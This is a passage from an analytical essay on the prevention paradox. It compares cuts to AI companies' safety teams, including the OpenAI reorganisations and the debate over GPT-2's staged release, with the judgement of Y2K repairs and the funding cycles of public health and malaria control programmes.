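A central group can also become a place where people file warnings and forget them, as The Next Web pointed out in arguing for the change. Embedding safety specialists in research teams could even protect a company from the prevention paradox, since a research manager with specialists on the team is more likely to see their test results than a director who gets a quarterly summary.

Rasmussen also offers some support for this view. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and by then the technology had changed. They therefore relied more on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and left the detailed rules to companies, where people who knew the local conditions wrote them. Rasmussen thought this made the traditional, separate safety organisation obsolete, because safety became part of ordinary decisions.

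That last step is also the main weakness of the argument. When safety becomes part of ordinary decisions, it competes in each one with cost and speed, the pressures Rasmussen blamed for accidents. A safety specialist who reports to the manager of a product that is behind schedule has a strong reason to keep quiet. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives supports assigning hard-to-measure work to separate people. Embedding also makes it harder to see how risks combine. Each department behind the Zeebrugge disaster was close to its own work, but none could see that the ferry as a whole had become unsafe.

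OpenAI's arrangement, with a single head of safety over the leaders for each area of risk, could work if that person sees all the evidence and can delay a release. To show that a reorganization was justified, a company could publish how many specialists and how much computing power safety work had before and after it, along with the decisions that safety findings changed. Without this information, outsiders can judge the change only by the company's stated intentions.

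Some teams may also close because their work is done. OpenAI said it ended its seven-person mission alignment team as part of a routine reorganization and that the members were doing similar work elsewhere, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up".

### GPT-2 and the charge that safety staff exaggerate

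A blunter defence of the cuts is that safety staff have raised false alarms. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019 that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was unusual then. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and released a version less than a tenth of that size.

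Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had surveyed people, who rated the credibility of the model's text at nearly 7 out of 10, and its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But no visible wave of fake news from GPT-2 followed, even though anyone could now download it.

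The critics therefore have a better argument than the usual "nothing happened". A lack of apparent harm while a safeguard is in place is weak evidence about whether it was needed. Here OpenAI removed the safeguard and there was still no apparent harm, which is evidence that the danger from this model was small. It isn't conclusive, since people who publish machine-written propaganda rarely label it, but OpenAI could reasonably have become less worried about similar models.

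In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI linked its caution over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, developers should treat early systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI wrote that it now expects gradual progress and learns by releasing models and watching how people use them.

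Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected to this account. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons of each step was already a form of gradual deployment. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but said this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. He also thought OpenAI's account implied a dangerous standard of proof, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent harm.

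A simple calculation supports Brundage's distinction between a warning that proves false and a bad decision. Suppose the harm that a delay would prevent is 50 times as bad as the delay itself. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. A team that asked for delays when the chance was 4% would be giving good advice, yet on average 24 of every 25 warnings would look like false alarms. But the same reasoning could excuse a team that was bad at forecasting. To tell the two apart, managers need the probabilities that the team gave in advance and enough cases to compare them with.

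The fears about GPT-2 were also early rather than baseless. By 2025, OpenAI was investigating and disrupting influence operations that used its products. But that year it moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and those investigations. OpenAI seems to consider the danger real but less severe than it once feared, which is a defensible reason to cut back on one kind of safety work. We can infer very little from this about whether warnings of biological or cyber attacks are exaggerated, since those depend on different abilities and evidence.

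### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about when companies cut safety teams, what happens to the work, and how a visible failure changes things.

| Explanation | When cuts come | What happens to the work | What a visible failure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention paradox | After quiet periods, from people who see little of the team's evidence | It shrinks, and release advice and safeguards suffer more than published research | The team regains budget and authority |
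| Commercial pressure | Around launches, rivals' releases and share listings, whether or not the period is quiet | Work that delays releases or uses many chips shrinks, while work that helps sales survives | Little, unless the failure costs money or brings rules that also bind rivals |
| Embedding | When specialists are needed during training, or when a project ends | It continues with similar resources and changes more decisions | The company repairs weak points but keeps specialists in the research teams |
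| Exaggerated warnings | After a feared harm fails to appear without the safeguard | It shrinks for that risk and continues for others | The company reverses the cut if the failure is of the kind the team warned about |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it often can't separate the first two explanations, because large developers release models so frequently that almost any cut will fall near a launch. A cut soon after a serious failure would count against the prevention paradox, but either commercial pressure or embedding could still explain it.

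Evidence of what happens to the work after a reorganization is harder to find but more useful. The company has a good case that it only moved its specialists if they keep their computing power and their objections still delay releases, but not if they keep their job titles and spend their time on product features. Expensive research on the safety of future models is a particularly good test of whether commercial pressure or the prevention paradox explains the cuts. The prevention paradox should leave this research largely intact because it produces papers that executives can see, while commercial pressure should lead to cuts because the research needs chips that could train or run a product.

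The causes can also combine. A company under commercial pressure always has a reason to cut safety work, because it wants the time and chips for its next release, and a long period without visible failures may remove the strongest objection. In that case, a visible failure should restore a safety team's authority until memories of it fade.

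## Whether the Y2K repairs prevented anything, and how they were judged

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to keep their computers working after 31 December 1999. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the money had been wasted. Y2K has since become a stock example of the prevention paradox. Whether it is a good example depends on what the repairs prevented. The evidence on that is better than usual because some countries and firms did far less repair work than others.

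### The fault and the cost of repairing it

Programmers in the 1960s often stored years as two digits, since computer storage was expensive and much of the data sat on punched cards with only 80 columns. They didn't expect their programs to last until 2000, but many did. To find the age of a child born in 1995, such a program subtracts one two-digit year from another. In 1999 the answer is right:

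99 − 95 = 4

In 2000 it isn't:

00 − 95 = −95

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, describes a failure at Berlin's German Opera. The payroll software treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old, and some employees lost a subsidy for families with children. A program could produce this error by subtracting 95 from 00 and dropping the minus sign.

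The most reliable repair was to store all four digits of the year, but then every system that exchanged data with the program had to change too. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and had the program interpret, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Many companies bought a new system instead.

Estimates of the total cost differ widely. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of a special US Senate committee, collected several, including figures from the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC).

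| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

The highest estimate of Y2K spending in the United States is more than double the lowest. Organisations never agreed on how to count it, and many allowed a dollar for each line of code. It is also unclear how much of the price of a new computer counts as Y2K spending if the company would have bought one two years later anyway. The Commerce Department thought some of the spending went to such early purchases.

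The British government checked more than 300,000 of its own critical systems, according to its report *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). The Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its business. It found that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, which took up to 1,350 staff at a time and cost about £150 million.

### Evidence that the danger was small

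*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) is the fullest statement of the sceptics' case. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued before 2000 that most organisations should "fix on failure", meaning wait and repair whatever broke. In the paper, Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed work in advance, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K achieved nothing.

Much of the argument rests on a comparison between countries. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on its critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, but neither these countries nor Eastern Europe had serious trouble. American officials suggested that less prepared countries had depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this explanation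 absurd for Italy, and points out that countries still running old mainframes and programs from the 1970s should have had the worst failures.

Small firms offer a similar comparison. American officials had worried about the country's 23 million small businesses because many were not ready, but few reported failures. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the national effort, argued that firms seldom report problems they can fix quickly. In surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. In Quiggin's view, the council's argument amounts to saying that small firms successfully fixed problems after they occurred.

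Quiggin also thinks officials could have predicted that no critical systems would fail in 2000. Many computers had to handle dates in 2000 well before the year arrived, for example because an organization's 2000 financial year began in 1999. Gartner expected 35% of all Y2K failures to happen during 1999, which left a little less than twice as many for 2000. Reportedly, no critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

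That inference is good evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence against a few serious failures. If the true average for 1999 had been one critical failure, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none, and roughly two more would have been expected in 2000. Engineers had also repaired many systems by 1999, which partly explains why that year was quiet.

The sceptics were clearly right about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. The most alarming predictions were about these chips, because nobody could rewrite them all in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. The Senate committee acknowledged that by the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the expected rate to 0.001%. The original forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2,000.

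### Evidence that the repairs prevented harm

Unlike most people who work in prevention, Y2K engineers could see what would happen without their repairs by setting a machine's clock forward.

Chrysler tested an assembly plant for Y2K faults in 1997. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the payroll time clocks stopped working. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut it down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had faults. The rate was very low, but Kraft would have had to stop a production line if it could not be sure that the food was properly cooked.

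Thomas gives these examples and many others, including a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. The clock tests are hard to dismiss, even though Thomas is an expert witness with an interest in the answer and some of the cases come from colleagues or from websites that collected Y2K stories. The tests show that real systems would have stopped, but not that people would have died. A reactor that shuts down is in its safest state, and Quiggin argues that competent designers build critical equipment to fail safely in this way.

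The comparison between countries is also imperfect, because those that did little benefited from the work of those that did a lot. Suppliers corrected software and equipment they had sold worldwide, and multinational companies checked their plants abroad. British Telecom started early and shared what it learned with other telephone companies. In 1996, consultants expected to charge $1–2 per line to repair business code. Automated tools later reduced the cost to a few cents per line, so a country that started in 1999 could do the same work for much less.

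Italy also spent more than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes estimates of each country's 1999 Y2K spending per telephone line from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up with United Nations backing. The figures were about $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Telephone lines are a crude stand-in for computers, but on this measure Italy spent half as much as the United States that year.

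Quiggin replied that if every device needed its own check, late starters should not have benefited so much from other people's work, and that if they did benefit, Australia could have waited too. That is a good argument for any one country to wait, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the tools and find the faults first.

Some failures occurred despite the repairs. The worst well-documented one was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, where a computer estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From 4 January 2000 it miscalculated the women's ages, which heavily affect the risk, and wrongly put 150 women in the low-risk group. Four of them had babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

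The error lasted until 24 May. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but thought they were seeing a different mix of patients. An official inquiry blamed the service's earlier success, which had produced "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". The newspaper reported that a routine audit found the error, while Thomas credits a health visitor who noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

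The Sheffield case shows a weakness in the policy of fixing on failure, which works only if somebody notices the failure. A dead cash register is obvious, but a wrong number that looks plausible can do harm for months. No one knows how many such errors the repairs prevented.

Other failures were brief. An American military satellite system lost its ability to process intelligence just after midnight Greenwich time, and Thomas reports that a faulty Y2K repair caused it. Wind-shear warnings, which alert pilots to dangerous changes in the wind, stopped at eight American sites for about two hours. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, noted that the outage could have affected flights in severe weather.

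The total number of failures is unknown, and lists of them can include too many or too few. Thomas repeats a news report of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, including Spain, but the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) mentions only two non-critical faults at Spanish plants and a weather-monitoring fault at a Japanese one. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the Center, although reliable news services had reported many there. Companies also had little reason to admit faults. An anonymous insider in finance, quoted in Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*, described a steady run of small failures that firms kept quiet about for fear of lawsuits.

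### Which spending was worthwhile

The evidence best supports the repair of large systems that used dates to make payments, collect taxes or produce medical results. The British tax authority spent £30 million on its systems, and the government estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the repairs were worthwhile if the chance of such a failure was above 10%. The estimate came from the people who had run the programme, but the Ministry of Defence's figures suggest that faults in old government systems were common.

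Suppliers' repairs to widely used software were probably even better value, because one repair protected thousands of customers. These repairs also explain why many of those customers didn't need a consultant.

The sceptics' evidence counts most against elaborate programmes in small organisations and against continuing to check embedded chips after tests had shown that the chips rarely failed. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls sitting on the board of a government body that was advised to check its microwave ovens even though it had no date-critical systems. Thomas concedes that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and that some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock.

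Nobody can say how much of the hundreds of billions went to each of these kinds of work. Quiggin complains that Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. A proper evaluation in 2000, when the engineers still had their test records, could have settled much of this.

### How people judged the work afterward

People involved in the repairs mostly defended them. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reports interviews with a dozen board-level executives and IT professionals, who firmly denied that American companies had overspent. The Senate committee also judged the expense necessary. Most of these people had approved or overseen the work, so they were not independent judges, but they had also seen the faults.

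Outsiders were much less impressed. In 2000, the publisher CMP Media surveyed 1,750 IT professionals and consumers, and 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K. More than 100 either used it as an example of a groundless scare or referred to a boom in equipment spending and the slump that followed.

Many Americans still think the Y2K problem was exaggerated. YouGov (2024) asked 1,000 American adults whether Y2K was a problem that people had managed effectively or an exaggerated one that had wasted time and resources. Only 25% of those who remembered being concerned and 9% of those who had not been concerned said it had been managed effectively. In both groups, far more people said it was exaggerated. Even so, more respondents approved than disapproved of how the government, banks and computer companies had handled it.

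Y2K also became a political argument. According to *An echo of Y2K* (Quiggin, 2009), the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, published its first commentary of this kind on 15 January 2000. Quiggin, himself a critic of the remediation programme, observes that self-described global warming sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K warnings, then adopted the failed prediction as a talking point once the date had passed. Thomas makes the same complaint about people who cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

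People took the small number of failures as a sign that the danger had been small, as the prevention paradox predicts. But not all of them were making the mistake of the forgetful manager, who looks only at a protected company. They could also see that less protected places had few failures, which is legitimate evidence, even if most people did not know how much those places had benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The popular judgment was roughly right about embedded chips but unfair to the engineers who repaired the large systems.

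### What happened to the organisations and budgets

The bodies that ran the effort closed quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. The President's Council stayed open through March to watch for leap-day problems, then closed (Nextgov, *President's Y2K council disbands*, 2000).

These closures are weak evidence that people who prevent problems lose their jobs because nothing goes wrong. The Senate committee's charter had always required it to disband, and the others were set up to deal with a single date. Closing them would have been just as sensible if everyone had appreciated their work. Quiggin says that some programmes due to run for several years shut within months, which fits the pattern better, but by then it had turned out that little work remained.

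Hardly anyone faced consequences for overspending on Y2K repairs. Quiggin argues that officials instead risked blame for doing too little. An official who recommended waiting would have been easy to sue if a system had failed, especially in the United States, while one who recommended a full programme could always credit it if nothing went wrong. Under those incentives, people spent more on prevention because its effects were invisible. An AI company might do the same if its executives expected courts to hold them responsible for a disaster.

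There is little sign that IT departments lost influence because of Y2K. The Senate committee and the British government both reported that senior managers now took computer systems more seriously, and Thomas says that more companies appointed a chief information officer who reported to a main board director. Spending on equipment did fall after the boom, but there are two simpler explanations than disappointment over Y2K. Companies that had replaced their computers early didn't need new ones for a while, and the collapse of internet shares that began in March 2000 cut technology budgets. Blaming disappointment would require evidence that budgets fell furthest where managers thought the repairs had been wasteful, and the available figures don't separate companies that way.

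Some of the gains outlasted the Y2K programme. Before Y2K, the US Department of Defense did not know how many mission-critical systems it had. The work forced organisations to draw up inventories, write contingency plans and document old programs, in some cases for the first time. One region of the British customs service used its new inventory to get rid of almost 60% of its local administrative systems with no loss of effectiveness. These benefits did not depend on the danger being real, so even a manager who thought the scare was nonsense could see them.

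The GAO warned in September 2000 that the government must not lose the momentum. Thomas thought the software industry lost it anyway. In 2017, companies still put cost and speed ahead of robust design, and many systems depended on single points of failure such as the GPS signal. Thomas suggested this was "perhaps because Y2K remediation was so successful", since industries tend to reorganise only after a catastrophe. This is the closest the Y2K record comes to the full prevention paradox, but it is one expert's guess, and software companies had put cost and speed first long before 2000.

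### How far the comparison reaches

Engineers knew what the Y2K fault was, so they could search for it in a program's code, repair it and set the computer's clock forward to check that the repair worked. AI researchers can test a model for known kinds of misbehaviour, but no test shows what it will do in every situation its users might create.

Y2K also had a fixed date, which gave everyone the same moment to judge the repairs. A company could put them off in 1997, but by late 1999 it had to finish them or accept the consequences. Managers who want to postpone a safety test on an AI model face no such deadline unless the company or a regulator sets one.

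Finally, the Y2K problem was nearly over once the date had passed. Some windowing repairs would fail later, since a program that read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 would read 20 as 1920, but most organisations could safely send their Y2K staff back to other work. An AI safety team's work has no such end, so a company that closed the team after a quiet period would give up protection it still needed.

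## Public health budgets between outbreaks

A health department never finishes its work, which makes it more like an AI safety team than the Y2K engineers were. A country that stops spraying against mosquitoes loses its protection against malaria, however few cases it had last year. Governments must therefore repeatedly decide whether to keep paying for prevention, and their budgets provide a long public record of those decisions.

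Public health specialists call the usual pattern of funding the cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens politicians, who vote for emergency money and then lose interest until the next outbreak. The pattern is easy to find in budgets, but it is harder to tell whether politicians lose interest because they think the danger has gone.

### American preparedness grants since 2001

Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The federal government responded with two grant programmes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs Public Health Emergency Preparedness, which pays state and local health departments for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency staff. The Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and ambulance services plan for a sudden rush of patients.

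Most of the figures below come from Trust for America's Health, a nonprofit that campaigns for larger public health budgets. Its report *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop et al., 2020) gives the early amounts and those for 2020. A later edition (McKillop and Lieberman, 2024) and *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) give the recent ones. The 2016 amounts are from Homeland Security Today's *States' Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The last two columns convert the amounts to 2024 dollars with the consumer price index, assuming 3% inflation a year after 2024.

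| Budget year | Emergencies | State grants ($m) | Hospital programme ($m) | State grants, 2024 dollars | Hospital programme, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Anthrax, just after the budget year ended | None | None | None | None |
| 2002 | | 940 | – | 1,640 | – |
| 2004 | | – | 515 | – | 855 |
| 2016 | After H1N1 flu (2009–10), late in the Ebola epidemic, during Zika | 651 | 255 | 850 | 335 |
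| 2020 | COVID-19 begins | 675 | 276 | 820 | 335 |
| 2024 | After the COVID-19 emergency | 735 | 305 | 735 | 305 |
| 2026 | | 735 | 307 | 695 | 290 |

The last two hospital figures cover a slightly wider budget line than the hospital grants alone. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal agency that runs the programme, puts the grants at $240 million for 2026 in its operating plan (ASPR, 2026).

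By 2016, the state grants had lost almost half their purchasing power and the hospital programme about 60%, despite the H1N1 and Ebola outbreaks in the intervening years. Fading memories of anthrax may explain part of the decline. But some early spending, such as equipping laboratories, didn't need repeating every year, and overall public health spending fell in real terms after the 2008 recession.

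The fall in state grants after 2020 was less obvious because Congress raised them by 9% in cash. Prices rose faster, so by 2026 the grants bought about 15% less than when COVID-19 arrived. This could happen without anyone deciding that the risk was low, because Congress only had to leave the amount roughly where it was.

Emergency money came on top of these grants and was far larger. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), one-off appropriations increased public health capacity for a short time. One law in March 2020 put $27 billion into a federal emergency health fund, as much as forty years of state grants at that year's rate. In 2021, the CDC's programme for reading the genes of pathogens received a single payment of more than $1.7 billion, while its regular budget was $40 million a year.

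McKillop and Lieberman point out that short-term funding makes it hard for health departments to keep staff and often comes with narrow conditions. When mpox broke out during the pandemic, for example, health departments could not easily use COVID-19 money for mpox vaccination clinics.

Funding also seems to go to harms that people can see. The CDC's funding for preventing and tracking opioid overdoses rose from $125 million in 2017 to nearly $506 million in 2024, while the state preparedness grants barely changed. This fits the prevention paradox, but it could also be a sensible choice, since overdoses were killing more than 100,000 Americans a year and no one knew when the next pandemic would come.

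### What happened when countries stopped controlling malaria

Malaria gives much better evidence of what prevention was preventing, because the disease usually returns when control stops. Climate, mosquitoes and living conditions give each place a natural potential for malaria. Epidemiologists express it as R₀, the average number of new infections that one infection would cause without control. If control prevents a fraction *c* of transmission, the number falls to

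R = R₀(1 − *c*)

If R₀ is 5 and spraying and treatment prevent 90% of transmission, R is 0.5 and the disease dies away. If the spraying and treatment stop, R goes back to 5 whether the country had a million cases last year or ten, so a low count is very weak evidence about R₀.

For *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched medical databases for every documented case in which malaria had risen for more than one season after control efforts had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Earlier writers had attributed 68 of them at least partly to a weakened control programme, 44 to conditions that favoured transmission, such as migration or new irrigation, and only 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides, often citing several causes for the same resurgence.

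Programmes weakened most often because they were short of money. The next most common reason was a category that combined complacency with poor execution. The motives are easier to tell apart in the individual cases than in these totals.

| Place | Why control weakened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Foreign aid ended in 1970, after malaria had become rare | Positive blood tests rose from 1.7% to 8.0% within six years |
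| Swaziland | Malaria no longer seemed a public health problem, and the staff fell from 36 to 7 | Epidemics with thousands of cases |
| Western Kenya | Local government took over the cost, which equalled the district's whole health budget | A "striking increase" within two years |
| India | American supplies of insecticide ended, leaving a shortfall of over 30% | Annual cases rose from about 100,000 in 1965 to 6 million in 1976 |
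| Ethiopia | Donors left after a military regime took power in 1974 | Yearly cases per 1,000 people rose from 1.1 in 1980 to 65.9 in 1989 |
| Zanzibar | American officials thought their 1980s project had failed | Infection rates on one island rose from 23% to over 60% in five years |

The cases in Cohen and colleagues' paper support the claim that success was one of several reasons support for malaria control ended. The paper argues for a stronger claim, that most of the financial and operational threats to malaria control come from an "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, in which success makes the disease less visible and the programme easier to cut. Only Thailand and Swaziland clearly fit this paradox. In Kenya, the district could not afford the spraying, India depended on a donor whose commitment had run out, and politics ended the aid to Ethiopia. In Zanzibar, donors left because the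 programme looked like a failure.

Cohen and colleagues note other limits of their review. Earlier writers gave detailed analysis for only 45 of the 273 causes they suggested, though 27 of those 45 concerned weakened programmes. Because the review started from resurgences, it can't show how often success leads to neglect. Cohen and colleagues cite a list of 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and only four of them appear among the resurgences.

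The evidence that control had been working is stronger. A trial in Garki, Nigeria, cut the share of people infected with malaria to below 5%, and the share rose back to about 50% after the trial ended. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a Ugandan programme in which spraying reduced malaria, cases returned quickly when the programme stopped, and spraying worked again when it resumed.

New York City's experience with tuberculosis is harder to interpret. As cases declined, the authorities closed clinics and hospital beds, and the city's fiscal crisis in the 1970s led to further cuts. The health department counted 3,811 cases in 1992, nearly three times as many as in 1978, and drug-resistant strains had become more common. The city then paid for far more outreach workers, who watched patients take their medicine, and cases fell by 21% in two years. Common estimates put the cost of the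 resurgence at more than $1 billion.

Earlier success had made tuberculosis programs easy to cut, but the city was nearly bankrupt and would have looked for savings anyway. Cases also rose because HIV made many people who carried the infection much more likely to fall ill, and because the infection spread in crowded homeless shelters.

### Why voters pay for relief

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters do little to reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. On average, doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point.

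Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet a president would gain no votes for spending on preparedness and some for sending relief payments after a disaster. The $15 is an average for natural disasters, so we can't use it to work out what another dollar for hospital planning would save.

Their finding can hold even if voters still think disasters are likely, because people who worry about floods can't reward a politician for a flood-prevention grant they have never heard of. Politicians are in much the same position as Holmstrom and Milgrom's engineer, who puts effort into whatever the employer can measure.

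### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Governments sometimes cut prevention even when they are unlikely to have forgotten what it is for. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, yet in March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era money that the CDC administered. Most of it supported laboratories and disease tracking. Courts blocked the move for the states that sued, and the cases were still unresolved at the end of the year.

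President Trump's 2026 budget proposal went further. It would have cut the CDC's budget by about half and state preparedness grants by 52%, according to the *Friday Letter* of ASPPH, an association of public health schools. It would also have ended the Hospital Preparedness Program. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund 'wasteful.'* (2025) gives the official explanation that the programme "has been wasteful and unfocused" and that ending it would let states and cities fund their own plans properly.

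The country had 2,285 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1991. Flu killed 280 children in the 2024–25 season, more than in any other season since reporting began in 2004, apart from the H1N1 pandemic. This period doesn't fit the simple story that successful prevention makes people forget the threat, which then leads to budget cuts.

Part of the explanation is that the emergency had ended. Congress had meant most of the COVID-19 money to be temporary, and in 2023 it had already cancelled about $13.2 billion of it in a deal to avoid a default on the national debt. Taking back unspent emergency funds can be reasonable, but health departments had come to rely on them for ordinary work that their regular budgets didn't cover.

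Political opposition explains more of the proposed cuts to regular programmes. McKillop and Lieberman warned in 2024 that the politicisation of pandemic measures, along with misinformation, had increased hostility toward health officials and agencies. People who had lived through school closures and vaccine mandates were well aware of the CDC, and many were angry with it. A visible disaster can discredit the people whose job was to prevent it, whether or not they had the means to do so.

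The White House's stated case against the hospital programme concerned waste and who should pay, and didn't depend on disasters being unlikely. The charge of waste was hard to refute. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports that the department awarded almost $900 million through the two programmes in 2024. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the department did not adequately track whether states and cities could respond effectively to an emergency. Without that evidence, Congress could not easily tell whether a programme was valuable or wasteful.

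Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts and kept the state grants at $735 million in the law that Trump signed in February 2026. But by May the CDC had lost about 3,600 staff, or 28% of its workforce, since late 2024, according to *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (Trust for America's Health, 2026). The department had also released most of the 2025 hospital grants nearly three months late. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that having a line in a funding document "doesn't mean it's going to stay there."

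### What kept some budgets intact

The preparedness grants survived partly because so many places received them. The CDC pays 62 state, local and territorial health departments, so a cut affects the home state of every member of Congress. Officials in Republican Texas and Democratic California both defended the hospital programme, which had given Texas more than $20 million that year and California nearly $29 million. The Texas health department said the state was unlikely to replace the money soon, because its budget was final until August 2027.

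Funding also did better for some kinds of preparedness than for others. The 2019 amounts for the first four lines below come from *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019*, a spending plan from the Department of Health and Human Services. The last column adjusts for inflation of about 30%.

| What the money pays for | 2019 ($m) | 2026 ($m) | Change after inflation |
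|---|---|---|---|
| Developing vaccines, drugs and tests | 562 | 1,050 | +44% |
| National stockpile of medical supplies | 604 | 1,000 | +27% |
| Buying treatments for bioterrorism and similar threats | 735 | 850 | −11% |
| Hospital preparedness | 265 | 307 | −11% |
| State and local preparedness | 675 | 735 | −16% |

Spending grew on vaccines and masks, which Americans had most obviously lacked in 2020, while grants for planning and trained staff shrank. The money seems to have gone to the shortages that people remembered. It may also help that officials can count the masks in a warehouse, but that can't be the whole reason, because treatments for bioterrorism are just as easy to count and their budget fell too.

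Congress has also tried earmarking. In 2010 it created the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was supposed to provide $2 billion a year by 2015. Congress soon began using the fund to pay for other things, including a tax cut in 2012. The fund will not reach $2 billion until 2030, and it is on course to lose $12.95 billion of the $33 billion planned for 2013 to 2029. Trump's proposal for 2027 would abolish it.

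The earmark still did some good. In 2024 the fund supplied 13% of the CDC's budget and paid for its entire $682 million immunisation programme. Earmarking keeps prevention from being forgotten, but it also makes the money more visible to people who might want to spend it elsewhere.

Donors to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pledge money for three years at a time, so a country is less likely to lose its mosquito nets after one good season. Donors can still pledge less in the next round. Cohen and colleagues recommended longer and more predictable funding, and suggested that governments treat malaria control like childhood vaccination, as a routine service that continues however many cases there are.

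Vaccination is a good counterexample to the prevention paradox. Many countries have kept vaccinating nearly all their children against diseases that most parents have never seen. Support can weaken, as falling American vaccination rates and the measles outbreaks of 2025 show, but people can keep supporting prevention for decades without seeing its benefits if the work is routine and they understand why it matters.

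### What carries over to a company

Companies can fall into the same cycle of panic and neglect. After an embarrassing incident, an AI developer might give its safety team temporary staff and computing power, then withdraw them a year later, when the team has just learned to use them. If the team can use these resources only to prevent a repeat of that incident, it may be no better prepared for a different one. Health departments had a similar problem when they could not easily spend COVID-19 money on mpox.

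A flat budget is also a risk. Inflation reduced the value of the preparedness grants by a few percent a year, but an AI company can grow much faster than prices do, so a safety team on a flat budget would shrink relative to the company much faster than the grants lost value. The CDC's losses in 2025 and 2026 show that a team can also keep its budget and still lose the people who know how to do the work.

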